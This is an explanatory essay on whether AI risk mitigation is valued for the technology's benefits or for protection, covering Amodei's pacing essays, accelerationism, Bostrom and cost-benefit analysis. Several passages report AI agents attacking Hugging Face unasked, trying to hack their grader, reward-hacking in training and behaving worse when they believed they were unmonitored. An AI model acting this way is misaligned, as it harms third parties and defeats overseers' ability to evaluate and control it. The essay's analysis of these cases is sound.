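# Why reduce the risks of a technology: to reach its benefits, or for the sake of safety itself?

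## What it means to value mitigation for its benefits or for its own sake

Mitigation is work to make a dangerous technology safer while people go on building or using it. It includes any action that lowers the chance or severity of a harm, from putting a guard on a machine to setting tests that an artificial intelligence (AI) system must pass before its release. Hardly anyone objects to mitigation itself, but people have long disagreed about why it is worth doing. Some want a technology to be safe so that everyone can enjoy its benefits. Others would want the protection whatever the technology offered, and still others would rather nobody built it at all, or at least not yet.

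Car brakes are an example of mitigation valued for its benefits. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, the economist Schumpeter remarked that cars travel faster than they otherwise would because they have brakes. He was drawing an analogy to business, where he argued that patents and restrictive pricing make firms willing to invest in a market that could change at any moment, even though these practices look like obstacles to growth. The remark is also true of cars, because drivers can safely go faster if they can stop. The value of the brakes therefore depends on the value of driving, and if the car is not worth driving, it is hard to see why anyone should pay for brakes.

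An asteroid defence programme looks for asteroids on a collision course with Earth and prepares to deflect them. Its purpose is to protect people on the ground, not to get anything out of the asteroids, so it would be worth having even if asteroids had no use.

The claim that brakes are worth having only if the car is worth driving assumes that someone is free not to drive it. If a neighbour insists on driving a worthless car anyway, the pedestrians on his street have an excellent reason to want brakes on it, and that reason doesn't depend on where he is going.

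### Ends, means and "for its own sake"

A thing has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else, and final value if it is good as an end. Asteroid defence has instrumental value, just as brakes do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs be satisfied, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Such explanations eventually end at something whose goodness does not derive from anything further.

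Telescopes and rockets for asteroid defence are means to an end, just as brakes are. We value them because they could deflect an asteroid that would otherwise hit a city and kill people. The difference is that our reasons for valuing brakes include the benefits of driving, whereas we can explain the value of asteroid defence by the lives it would save, without appealing to any benefit of asteroids.

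Philosophers have traditionally treated "intrinsic" as the opposite of "instrumental", which Korsgaard (1983) argued in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* confuses two different contrasts. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, explains that one contrast is about how people value things, as ends or as means to something else, and the other is about where things get their value, from themselves or from an outside source. Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a plastic parka, even if the parka kept the cold out better, so they value the coat as an end and not just as a way of staying warm. But it would be absurd to call the coat valuable in itself, because nobody would have thought about coats if human beings did not feel the cold.

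Someone can therefore value a thing as an end without its being valuable in itself, and this applies to mitigation too. A safety engineer may love the craft and do it for its own sake, but that is no more evidence of the work's worth than a miser's love of money for its own sake, in Langton's example, is evidence of money's worth. A thing can also have value that nobody recognizes. Langton notes that penicillin had its usefulness for millennia before anyone knew of it. What moves a person to do safety work is thus distinct from what makes the work worth doing, and from here on "ground" means the latter.

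It is difficult to make sense of the idea that mitigation is valuable in itself. Mitigation always reduces some risk to somebody, so without a hazard and people exposed to it, there is no mitigation that could have value.

A more careful proposal borrows from Korsgaard, who held that people value certain luxurious instruments for their own sakes "under the condition of their usefulness". Mitigation may likewise be an end in its own right, provided that it protects someone. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that the examples behind this idea fail. He reasons that if a thing has final value, its value does not derive from the value of something else. The coat in one example is supposed to have final value partly because it is useful, and it is useful because being warm is valuable. Since "because" is transitive, the coat's value derives from the value of being warm and so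 cannot be final. Tucker thinks the value in these examples is sentimental. The dispute continues, but it matters little for mitigation, which could not be an end at all if Tucker is right, and could be one only while it protected people if Korsgaard is.

The phrase "mitigation for its own sake" is ambiguous. Read literally, it makes the act of reducing risk an end, and almost nobody believes that. Suppose astronomers refine their measurements and find that a threatening asteroid will miss. Someone who valued reducing risk as an end would lose something, because there would be one less risk to reduce. They would also have a reason to create new hazards in order to reduce them.

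People who defend mitigation for its own sake mean that it has a justification that doesn't depend on the technology's benefits. This is much weaker than claiming that its value depends on nothing else, because mitigation still depends on many other things, above all on there being people to protect. Mitigation may also be more than a tool. Langton notes that a man can value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage without treating the ring as a device for producing anything. Some precautions seem similar. A factory owner who fits a filter because she owes it to the families living downwind acts for their sake, and she may think she owes it to them even if the filter turns out never to have caught anything.

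### Three views and four policies

On the benefit-based view, mitigation matters mainly because it lets people reach the technology's benefits. An accident is bad partly because of the harm it does, but mostly because it keeps people from getting those benefits.

On the protection view, mitigation matters because it protects what already exists, or because people owe it to one another, regardless of the technology's benefits. Someone who holds this view would want the same safeguards on a technology with very little expected benefit.

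On the refusal view, nobody should build the technology, or a specified form of it, either ever or until specified conditions are met. For example, a person may oppose building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but not object to software that reads X-rays.

Two questions help to place a person among these views. Would the work matter if the technology had no benefits? And would the mission be complete if nobody ever built the technology? Someone who holds the benefit-based view will mostly answer no to both, because without the technology, what she was working towards would never arrive. A protector will say that the work would still matter and that the mission would be complete, at least as far as this technology's dangers go. Someone who holds the refusal view will give the same answers, so to distinguish the two, one also has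 to ask whether good enough safeguards would resolve the person's concerns.

The answers are sometimes less clear-cut. A believer in benefits may still want to mitigate the risks of a technology with no benefits if somebody is building it regardless, because she is then in the position of the pedestrians and wants brakes like everyone else. This is why the definition says "mainly". A protector, in turn, may want to protect people from cancer, which is part of the background hazard, the yearly chance of death that people face without the new technology. If the technology would cure cancer, she can no longer say that the mission is complete when nobody builds it. Her view then begins to overlap with the benefit-based view, and the disagreement is about how to weigh rescuing people from an existing danger against imposing a new one on them.

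A person with any of these views could support any of roughly four policies toward the technology: building fast, pacing (slowing the gains in capability), pausing (stopping them for a time), or banning (forbidding them with no fixed end). The table gives a possible reason for each policy under each view.

| | Build fast | Pace | Pause | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit-based view** | Delay costs lives that the technology would save | A disaster would cost more of the benefits than a slower pace does | Waiting makes it likelier that the benefits arrive at all | The benefits are out of reach, or a safer route leads to them |
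| **Protection view** | The technology would remove a greater danger than it brings | Safeguards need time to catch up | Nobody should run the risk until the safeguards work | No safeguard could be good enough |
| **Refusal view** | Only for forms that the refusal leaves alone | Only for forms that the refusal leaves alone | The conditions for building are not yet met | No conditions would be enough |

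People who want a technology's benefits can disagree about how much to slow its development for safety. RealClearMarkets' *AI Doomsayers Shouldn't Fear Human Progress* (2023), an opinion piece against government brakes on AI, argues that slower development risks the loss of countless lives. It adds that regulation would hold back the innovation that will produce AI's "seatbelt". This is close to the position of the accelerationist, who holds that the benefits call for speed and that most mitigation does more harm than good. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, starts from a similar view of the benefits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that he works on AI because it could greatly improve human life, but he wants companies to slow down.

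They disagree mostly about how dangerous the systems are and whether safety research would make good use of the extra time. Someone who changes their mind about these facts can change position while keeping the same reason for reducing risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but then says that his company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

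It is risky to infer someone's reasons for supporting mitigation from his proposals or complaints. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) compares Amodei's September essay with the statements of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives. The article finds that the two men agree on the diagnosis and differ only on the solution. Coxon's charge sounds like the protection view, since people can object to strangers gambling with their lives without asking how large the benefits might be. But someone who cared mainly about the benefits could make the same charge if he thought the gamble was a bad one.

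The refusal view differs from the others in the table because it is nearly a policy already. A person who calls for a halt still has to explain why. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists, among the reactions to Amodei's essay, the view that pacing falls far short and the technology must stop entirely. That demand could come from a protector who has given up on safeguards, or from someone who thinks it is wrong to make such a thing however well it turns out. It could even come from someone who wants the benefits and is willing to wait for them.

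### Whose loss counts, and what waiting costs

Three further ideas do much of the work in arguments about speed and safety.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is a clear example.

How bad extinction would be depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting standard counts only the interests of people who exist anyway, while an impersonal standard also counts those of people who might come to exist. If everyone died painlessly tonight, the loss on a person-affecting standard would be the remaining years of those now alive. An impersonal standard would also count the lives of all the generations that would have followed.

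The opportunity cost of delay is the good lost because a technology arrives later. If a cure comes a year late, the loss includes everyone who dies of the disease in that year.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the three in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a short paper that people on several sides still use. It starts from the number of people an advanced civilisation could support if it spread beyond Earth. The local supercluster of galaxies holds about 10¹³ stars. If each could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans, 10²³ people could live at any one time, and every second of delay in spreading would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. For a utilitarian who wants the largest total well-being and counts possible people towards it, this looks like an overwhelming case for haste.

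Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that a total utilitarian should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so by this reckoning, lowering existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. This argument for extreme caution rests entirely on benefits, because it values safety as a way to make sure the enormous future happens.

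The calculation changes on a person-affecting standard. Extinction would then take about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote, or some 240 billion years of life. He considers that a very large disaster, but roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease, so reducing existential risk becomes a very important aim without dominating all others. This standard also gives a reason for speed. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to give less than about a one per cent chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy the far future, for instance through life extension. If they might, it matters that humanity gets there within their lifetimes. Someone who reasons this way has to balance the risk that these people die of old age during a delay against the risk that they die in a catastrophe that waiting would have prevented.

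The ten-million-year figure depends on the assumptions that possible people count in full and that the delay reduces the risk. A delay that doesn't reduce the risk is a pure loss on either standard.

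## Reducing risk in order to reach the benefits

Bostrom's argument for caution was about galaxies and billions of years. Most people who want AI to be safe for the sake of its benefits have something nearer in mind, like a cure for a disease that runs in the family. Dario Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, is the main example. Between October 2024 and November 2026 he published a series of essays on what AI could do for people and what could go wrong. His reason for working on risk hardly changes across them, but his view of how fast companies should develop AI changes a lot.

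### Amodei's reason, from 2024 to 2026

Amodei talked so much about danger that people tended to take him for a pessimist. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) was partly an answer to them. He wrote that one of his main reasons for focusing on risks is that they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future.

Most of the essay is about how good that future could be. Amodei imagines "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which could work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies. His most detailed forecast is for biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and many of them could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system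 of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent limits how often such discoveries happen, and that AI could make them at least ten times as frequent. Biology would then make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He doubts that it could make a century of progress in a single year, since cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

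The companion piece, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), covers the dangers of AI: systems that act against people, people who use AI to kill or to seize power, mass unemployment, and unforeseen side effects. He thought humanity had a good chance of overcoming these dangers and reaching a "hugely better world". He wanted governments to start with limited rules, mainly making companies disclose what they find in their models and keeping advanced chips from China. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

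Eight months later Amodei asked for a slowdown. In between, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. In September he explained that two developments had changed his mind. First, AI systems were starting to build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he feared that this could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

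None of this changed why Amodei cares. In the same essay he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In November, he added that he joined the field in 2014 because AI looked like the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments, and that he then wondered whether he should be working on it at all. Part of his answer was that the people who build and govern AI can change the probability of disaster, so he rejects the picture of developers rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

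### The argument, and why risk comes first

Put together, the essays contain an argument of roughly this form:

1. The benefits of advanced AI would be very large.
2. The main obstacle to them is the risk of a disaster.
3. The size of that risk depends on how people build and govern the technology.
4. So work that lowers the risk is work for the benefits.

This conclusion makes safety work only one way of helping to bring about the benefits, and someone who wanted cures might still do more good by running clinical trials. In his 2024 essay, Amodei argues that working on the risks has more leverage. He says market forces are already driving AI forward and will deliver many of its benefits whatever he does, whereas the risks are not predetermined and deliberate effort can change them a great deal.

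Suppose a technology's benefits are worth B if nothing goes badly wrong, and p is the chance that nothing does. The expected benefit is then p × B. If p is 90 per cent, raising it by one percentage point adds 0.01B. Someone who works on the benefits instead has to raise B by about 1.1 per cent to do as much good, which is a lot to ask of one person when companies already pay thousands of people to raise B. These figures are only an illustration, and if a large safety effort could barely raise p, working on the benefits would do more good.

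The leverage argument assumes that markets won't also supply the safety, but sometimes they do. Fortune (2026) pointed out that many of Anthropic's steps against catastrophe also made its models more reliable and controllable, which is what most business customers want. If customers will pay for a safety measure, no one has to be especially devoted to safety to provide it, so the argument applies best to measures they won't pay for. Blocking a model from helping with biological weapons is probably one of these, since very few customers would notice if the block were missing.

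The argument is also awkward for Dario Amodei as Anthropic's CEO, because if the benefits are coming anyway, the world does not need Anthropic to bring them. His reason for building AI then has to be that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer, and he does claim this.

### How well the premises hold up

Amodei admits that his forecasts of the benefits are guesses made without a rigorous method. The argument holds even if they are much too high, since a century of medical progress in thirty years would still be worth protecting. But if AI turns out to be mediocre, the argument gives people little reason to care about its safety, even though a mediocre system running a power station could still kill someone.

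The claim that risks are the only thing in the way is hard to reconcile with the rest of Amodei's essay, which discusses other obstacles to medical progress at length, such as noisy data, slow experiments and the bureaucracy of clinical trials. He thinks regulators, who took nine months to approve the mRNA vaccines for COVID, should arguably have taken about two. The claim makes more sense if these obstacles only delay the benefits, while a catastrophe could prevent them altogether. After a slow trial the drug still arrives, though too late for some people who are ill now.

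There is good evidence that builders' choices affect the risk. In an experiment Amodei describes, Anthropic's researchers trained Claude on tasks where it could cheat, and told it not to. It cheated anyway and then became destructive in other ways, as though it had decided that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by instead telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the training tasks.

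The same experiment is also a warning, because few people would have guessed that permitting cheating would fix the problem. Amodei suspects that training contains a vast number of such traps and that some will become clear only when it is too late. So choices matter, but the people making them may not know which ones are right. In November he went further and claimed that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The argument depends on something like this stronger claim, for which there is much less evidence.

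People who are more worried than Amodei reject that claim. They expect a sufficiently capable AI to seek power even if its makers are careful by today's standards, because power is useful for nearly any goal. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. He says they assume the AI will be "monomaniacally focused" on one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a jumble of humanlike motives from their training text.

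Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls this a clear strawman. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people worried about AI, who explains that the imaginary AI that wants nothing but paperclips has a single goal only to keep the example simple. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that wanted two things, or a hundred, would have just as much use for power. Mowshowitz also objects to "doomerism", Amodei's word for thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. He considers it a slur that lets Amodei avoid answering the actual arguments, and he quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who complains that Amodei never specifies whom he is criticizing.

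Mowshowitz is right, in his point about paperclips, that the number of goals an AI has is very little evidence of whether it would seek power. But Amodei also argues that today's models don't seem to pursue any goal as cleanly as the theory predicts, and this argument doesn't depend on how many goals they have. Mowshowitz predicts in reply that models will pursue goals more cleanly as they improve, but nobody yet has the evidence to settle whether they will.

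The two also disagree less than their quarrel suggests, since Amodei accepts a milder version of the worry, that some of the odd behaviour models develop could prove both persistent and destructive. He denies only that we can conclude from first principles that disaster is inevitable, or even probable. If he is wrong about that, someone who shares all his hopes for medicine should probably want the companies to stop until they have better methods.

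### Whether others would build it anyway

When Amodei calls stopping AI "infeasible and undesirable", he is making two separate claims. Stopping would be undesirable if people lost the benefits and gained nothing in return, and infeasible if others carried on regardless. In January he argued mostly that it is infeasible. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Anthropic cares who gets there first because, according to its *2028* (2026), governments like China's could soon use AI to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale.

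If one company stopped, it would plausibly change little in a field with several strong competitors. It is much harder to show that nobody could stop or slow the whole field. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulations shape what the market rewards. If he is right, whether everyone races depends partly on what governments choose to do, and companies have some influence over those choices.

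Amodei's change of mind is evidence against the January argument. He had said substantial slowing was untenable because rivals would not slow down. The two developments that persuaded him otherwise both concerned how dangerous AI is, and neither gave China a new reason to trust the United States. But they may have made more people want to slow down. Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported him soon after the September essay, although Trump and Xi Jinping rejected the idea.

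A slowdown in America might not give China the lead either. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the quality of large models depends mainly on computing power, where the United States has the advantage, and that most advances in either country quickly reach the other. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Both points support slowing down more than stopping, because Chinese companies with less to borrow could still make progress on their own and would eventually overtake a rival that had stopped.

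Amodei's position is now somewhere in between. He hopes that chip controls will hold back the autocracies for a few years, until they learn to make their own chips. The democracies could use that lead to build more carefully. His September plan keeps the condition that China must not pull ahead. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he also wants stronger protection against the theft and unauthorised copying of American models.

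### The race to the top, and when Anthropic would stop

If a rival would build much the same system a month later, a company that builds it first does little harm, but it also brings the benefits only a month sooner. So Amodei needs Anthropic to do something that the next company would not. His answer is a "race to the top", which means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like pressure to spread them to other companies. He doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one.

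Amodei's main example is hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Some public evidence also supports this account. In September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, people from outside organizations who would have the same access as employees, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

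Good examples have less effect on companies that ignore them. Amodei wrote in January that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices, and that he saw legislation as the only solution. He also concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic has reduced overall risk therefore depends on how much its rivals have learned from it compared with how much it has sped them up. Amodei believes the record proves him right, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. Karpf notes that the company is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public.

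Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely fits the benefit-based view well. If building AI is bound to end in disaster, the benefits aren't available, so stopping loses none of them. The promise also implies that he doesn't consider "others would build it" a sufficient excuse to continue, since others would presumably still be building it.

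He makes the promise in a parenthesis, without a test for when it would apply, and his other writing suggests that he would set a high bar. In January he wanted stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" before much more drastic action, and he gave little weight to theoretical arguments. Stewart objects that the burden of proof should be on developers to show that their project won't destroy the world, not on critics to prove that it will.

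A single incident probably wouldn't be enough. The attack on Hugging Face led Amodei to ask for pacing, and engineers can nearly always treat a failure as a fault to fix, as they did with the cheating model. A dangerous behaviour that kept coming back after every fix would be more convincing. So would looking inside a model and finding that it was hiding its aims, and that further training only taught it to hide them better.

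Even this kind of evidence may be hard to get. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell during some of its safety evaluations that it was being tested. When researchers altered another model's beliefs so that it thought it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. A more dangerous model might be better at passing the tests. A company that has promised to stop when the evidence warrants it also has reason to hope that the evidence is ambiguous, which is a good argument for having outsiders collect it.

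### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists want the same cures as Amodei, but they think his approach is wrong because the effort to prevent disasters is the main obstacle to the benefits.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and he called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented a form of murder. He listed "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a decades-long campaign against technology. Turner, a critic of the movement, describes its remedy in *Into What Anthropology?* as removing constraints so that markets, capital and computing power can operate freely.

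The philosopher Max More had worked out a calmer version in the mid-2000s. The precautionary principle, in its strict form, tells people to hold back a technology until they have good reason to think it safe. More's "proactionary principle" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict the technology, and requires them to count the opportunities they would destroy as carefully as the harms they would prevent. Drug approval shows why someone might want such a rule. When a regulator approves a bad drug, the victims can be identified and their families may sue, but people who die waiting for a good drug she has delayed rarely find out that it could have saved them. She is therefore likely to be too cautious unless something forces her to count both groups.

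This is a strong argument, and Amodei accepts a good deal of it. He thinks that regulations often backfire and that regulators are too slow with good medicines, and his father's death is the kind of loss that accelerationists have in mind. More's principle is mostly a rule for counting harms and benefits honestly, and a supporter of pacing could follow it too. An accelerationist must also claim that people can find out what is wrong with AI by using it and then fix it. This approach has worked tolerably well for cars and medicines because their failures left plenty of people alive to learn from them, but it wouldn't work for a failure that killed everyone.

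Andreessen denies that AI poses such a danger, and has called the idea that it would decide to kill humanity a category error. The attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to argue that AI systems only do what people ask of them, but it doesn't refute Andreessen, since nobody was hurt.

More recent calls for speed often appeal to winning rather than to cures. The US vice president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Alberto reports that when Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins AI wins". This goal differs from Andreessen's because a country can win a race without improving anyone's health.

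Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI would advance if nobody interfered. In July 2026 an open letter called for the ability to pace the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, observes that the letter's opponents want AI to go "fast", but the pace they picture, while very fast by historical standards, is "not all that fast". They may oppose a slowdown partly because they don't expect the speeds that frighten Amodei. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), by contrast, predicts an age of enormous progress packed into a very short time, and argues for slowing down so that society has a chance to adapt.

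Having the option to slow AI progress is also different from using it. An essay in the newsletter Noahpinion interprets the open letter as a case for building the option to control the pace of AI progress, and warns that slowing it "should not be taken lightly". Someone could agree with that warning and still want the option to slow down.

### Pacing as a way to go faster

Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, gives accelerationists a reason of their own to slow down: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." He adapts a saying popular with soldiers, that slow is smooth and smooth is fast. Like Schumpeter in his remark about brakes, Rao treats caution as a means to speed. If rushing leads to a crash and then a long halt, a steadier pace gets people to the benefits sooner.

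The De Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, years ahead of its American rivals. After two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, the authorities grounded the fleet, and investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue in the cabin. A redesigned Comet began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958, the same month as Boeing's 707, which went on to dominate the market. More testing at the start would almost certainly have delayed De Havilland less than the grounding and redesign did.

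It is less clear that it would have been quicker for passengers, who got their jets in 1958 anyway, partly from a competitor that had learned from the Comet. For Rao's slogan to hold for AI in general, and not just for the company that has the accident, a disaster at one company would have to delay everyone. That could happen if frightened governments halted the whole field, or if the damage itself were worldwide, as with the swarm Amodei fears.

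Other people believe almost the reverse of Rao's slogan. One common argument against a slowdown, listed in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is that faster work on AI makes progress smoother. In one version, chips and ideas pile up while developers wait, so progress leaps forward when they start again. Both sides want smooth progress, but they disagree about what developers would do during the slow period and just after it.

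Pacing has an advantage over a pause here, because companies would keep building and have less of a backlog to release at once. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. He defines pacing as choosing the speed of development, so that developers go faster when security is good and slower when institutions can't keep up. Choosing a speed requires some way to measure it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Leicht also thinks that nobody yet knows what pacing would involve in practice. Until somebody does, an accelerationist can reasonably doubt that slowing down would lead to speeding up later.

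## Reducing risk because people and what they value must be protected

Someone who expects nothing good from AI can still want it to be safe. The simplest reason is that a disaster would kill people who are alive now. Philosophers also appeal to people's right to a say in the dangers they face, the future that extinction would cut off, and people's attachment to what already exists.

### Saving people who are alive now

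Governments already spend money to keep people from dying in car crashes and from breathing dirty air. They often decide how much to spend by cost-benefit analysis, which compares the price of a safety measure with what people would pay for the protection. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to disasters that would kill billions. Their argument goes roughly like this:

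1. A government should fund a measure that saves its citizens' lives if the measure costs less than they would pay for that much extra safety.
2. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI put citizens at serious risk of death.
3. Some measures would lower the risk by enough to justify their cost.
4. So the government should fund those measures.

For the second premise, Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85 per cent a decade. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion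 people, so an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

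Economists put a price on reducing the risk of death using the "value of a statistical life". If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation uses values from about $7 million to $16.5 million, and Shulman and Thornley use the lowest.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
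|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 5/9 × 0.1 percentage points | about 0.055 points |
| American lives saved on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the whole benefit comes ten years from now | discounted at 7% a year | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans already alive | about 80% | $517 billion |

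Even the last figure is well above $400 billion. The two authors also think most of their assumptions are too cautious, and their best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

A sceptic should question the 0.1-point figure, because nobody has measured it. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, refuses to offer calculations about a world with superintelligence. He thinks the uncertainties are so large that the numbers would add nothing of substance to an argument.

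But Shulman and Thornley don't need an exact number. On their figures, the package pays for itself if it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe, so a critic has to believe the chance is smaller. They allow at most $10 billion of the package for AI safety and governance, and that part would pay for itself at about 1 in 65,000. Someone who thinks today's safety research achieves nothing, or even speeds AI up, could still deny that it meets this very low threshold.

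The case for preventing pandemics needs less guesswork than the case for preventing AI disasters. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have come about once a century, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters from which to estimate the risk. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

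The other obvious complaint is that the calculation leaves out the technologies' benefits. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000 about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, considers a similar complaint, that counting the harm from a risk without the benefits of taking it is bound to make people too cautious. The paper concedes that this is "partially fair".

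The omission matters little for most of Shulman and Thornley's package. Monitoring wastewater doesn't stop anyone from developing medicines, so the medicines don't affect whether the monitoring is worthwhile. But they do matter when a safety measure delays the technology. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for diseases, and they count this as a burden. The value of present lives can therefore justify a great deal of mitigation without any appeal to benefits, but a fair calculation has to subtract the benefits lost to any delay, valuing each life at the same amount throughout.

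There is also reason to doubt that governments will act on such calculations. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, finds that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, since there is less point in investing in a future that may never come, and so a greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it. This helps to explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Shulman and Thornley assume a risk of under 2 per cent a decade, at which the effect would be tiny compared with the 7 per cent a year by which they already discount the benefits.

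### Asking people before putting them at risk

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes a different argument, which depends much less on arithmetic. He imagines a taxi that reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the driver, his passenger and two of her closest relatives. The driver asks the passenger whether to try it, and of course she says no.

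Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. The new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but everyone's life was at stake and nobody had a reliable estimate of the odds. The taxi driver asked his passenger, but Altman had asked almost none of the eight billion people concerned. GPT-5 came out that month without the catastrophe Häggström had in mind. But a passenger could still object to a driver who jumped the gap without asking, even if the car landed safely.

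She could complain even if the jump had been a good bet for her. Suppose she was on her way to collect a fortune and would lose it if she arrived late. It would still be up to her whether to risk her life for it. The argument for mitigation is then:

1. People wrong someone if they expose her to a grave risk without her agreement, even if she would gain on average.
2. Companies that build ever more powerful AI expose everyone to a grave risk.
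3. Hardly anyone has agreed to it.
4. So these companies wrong people, unless they reduce the risk until it is no longer grave or obtain people's agreement.

The second premise is controversial. Many people would dispute Häggström's estimate that the present risk of extinction from AI is in the double-digit percentages, but he also argues that developers should have to prove that the risk is small.

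The first premise may seem to rule out ordinary activities such as driving, which endangers pedestrians every day without their agreement. Häggström points out that even crossing a street carries a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He wouldn't object to a risk of one in 10³⁰, so he needs to say how much larger a risk must be before he would.

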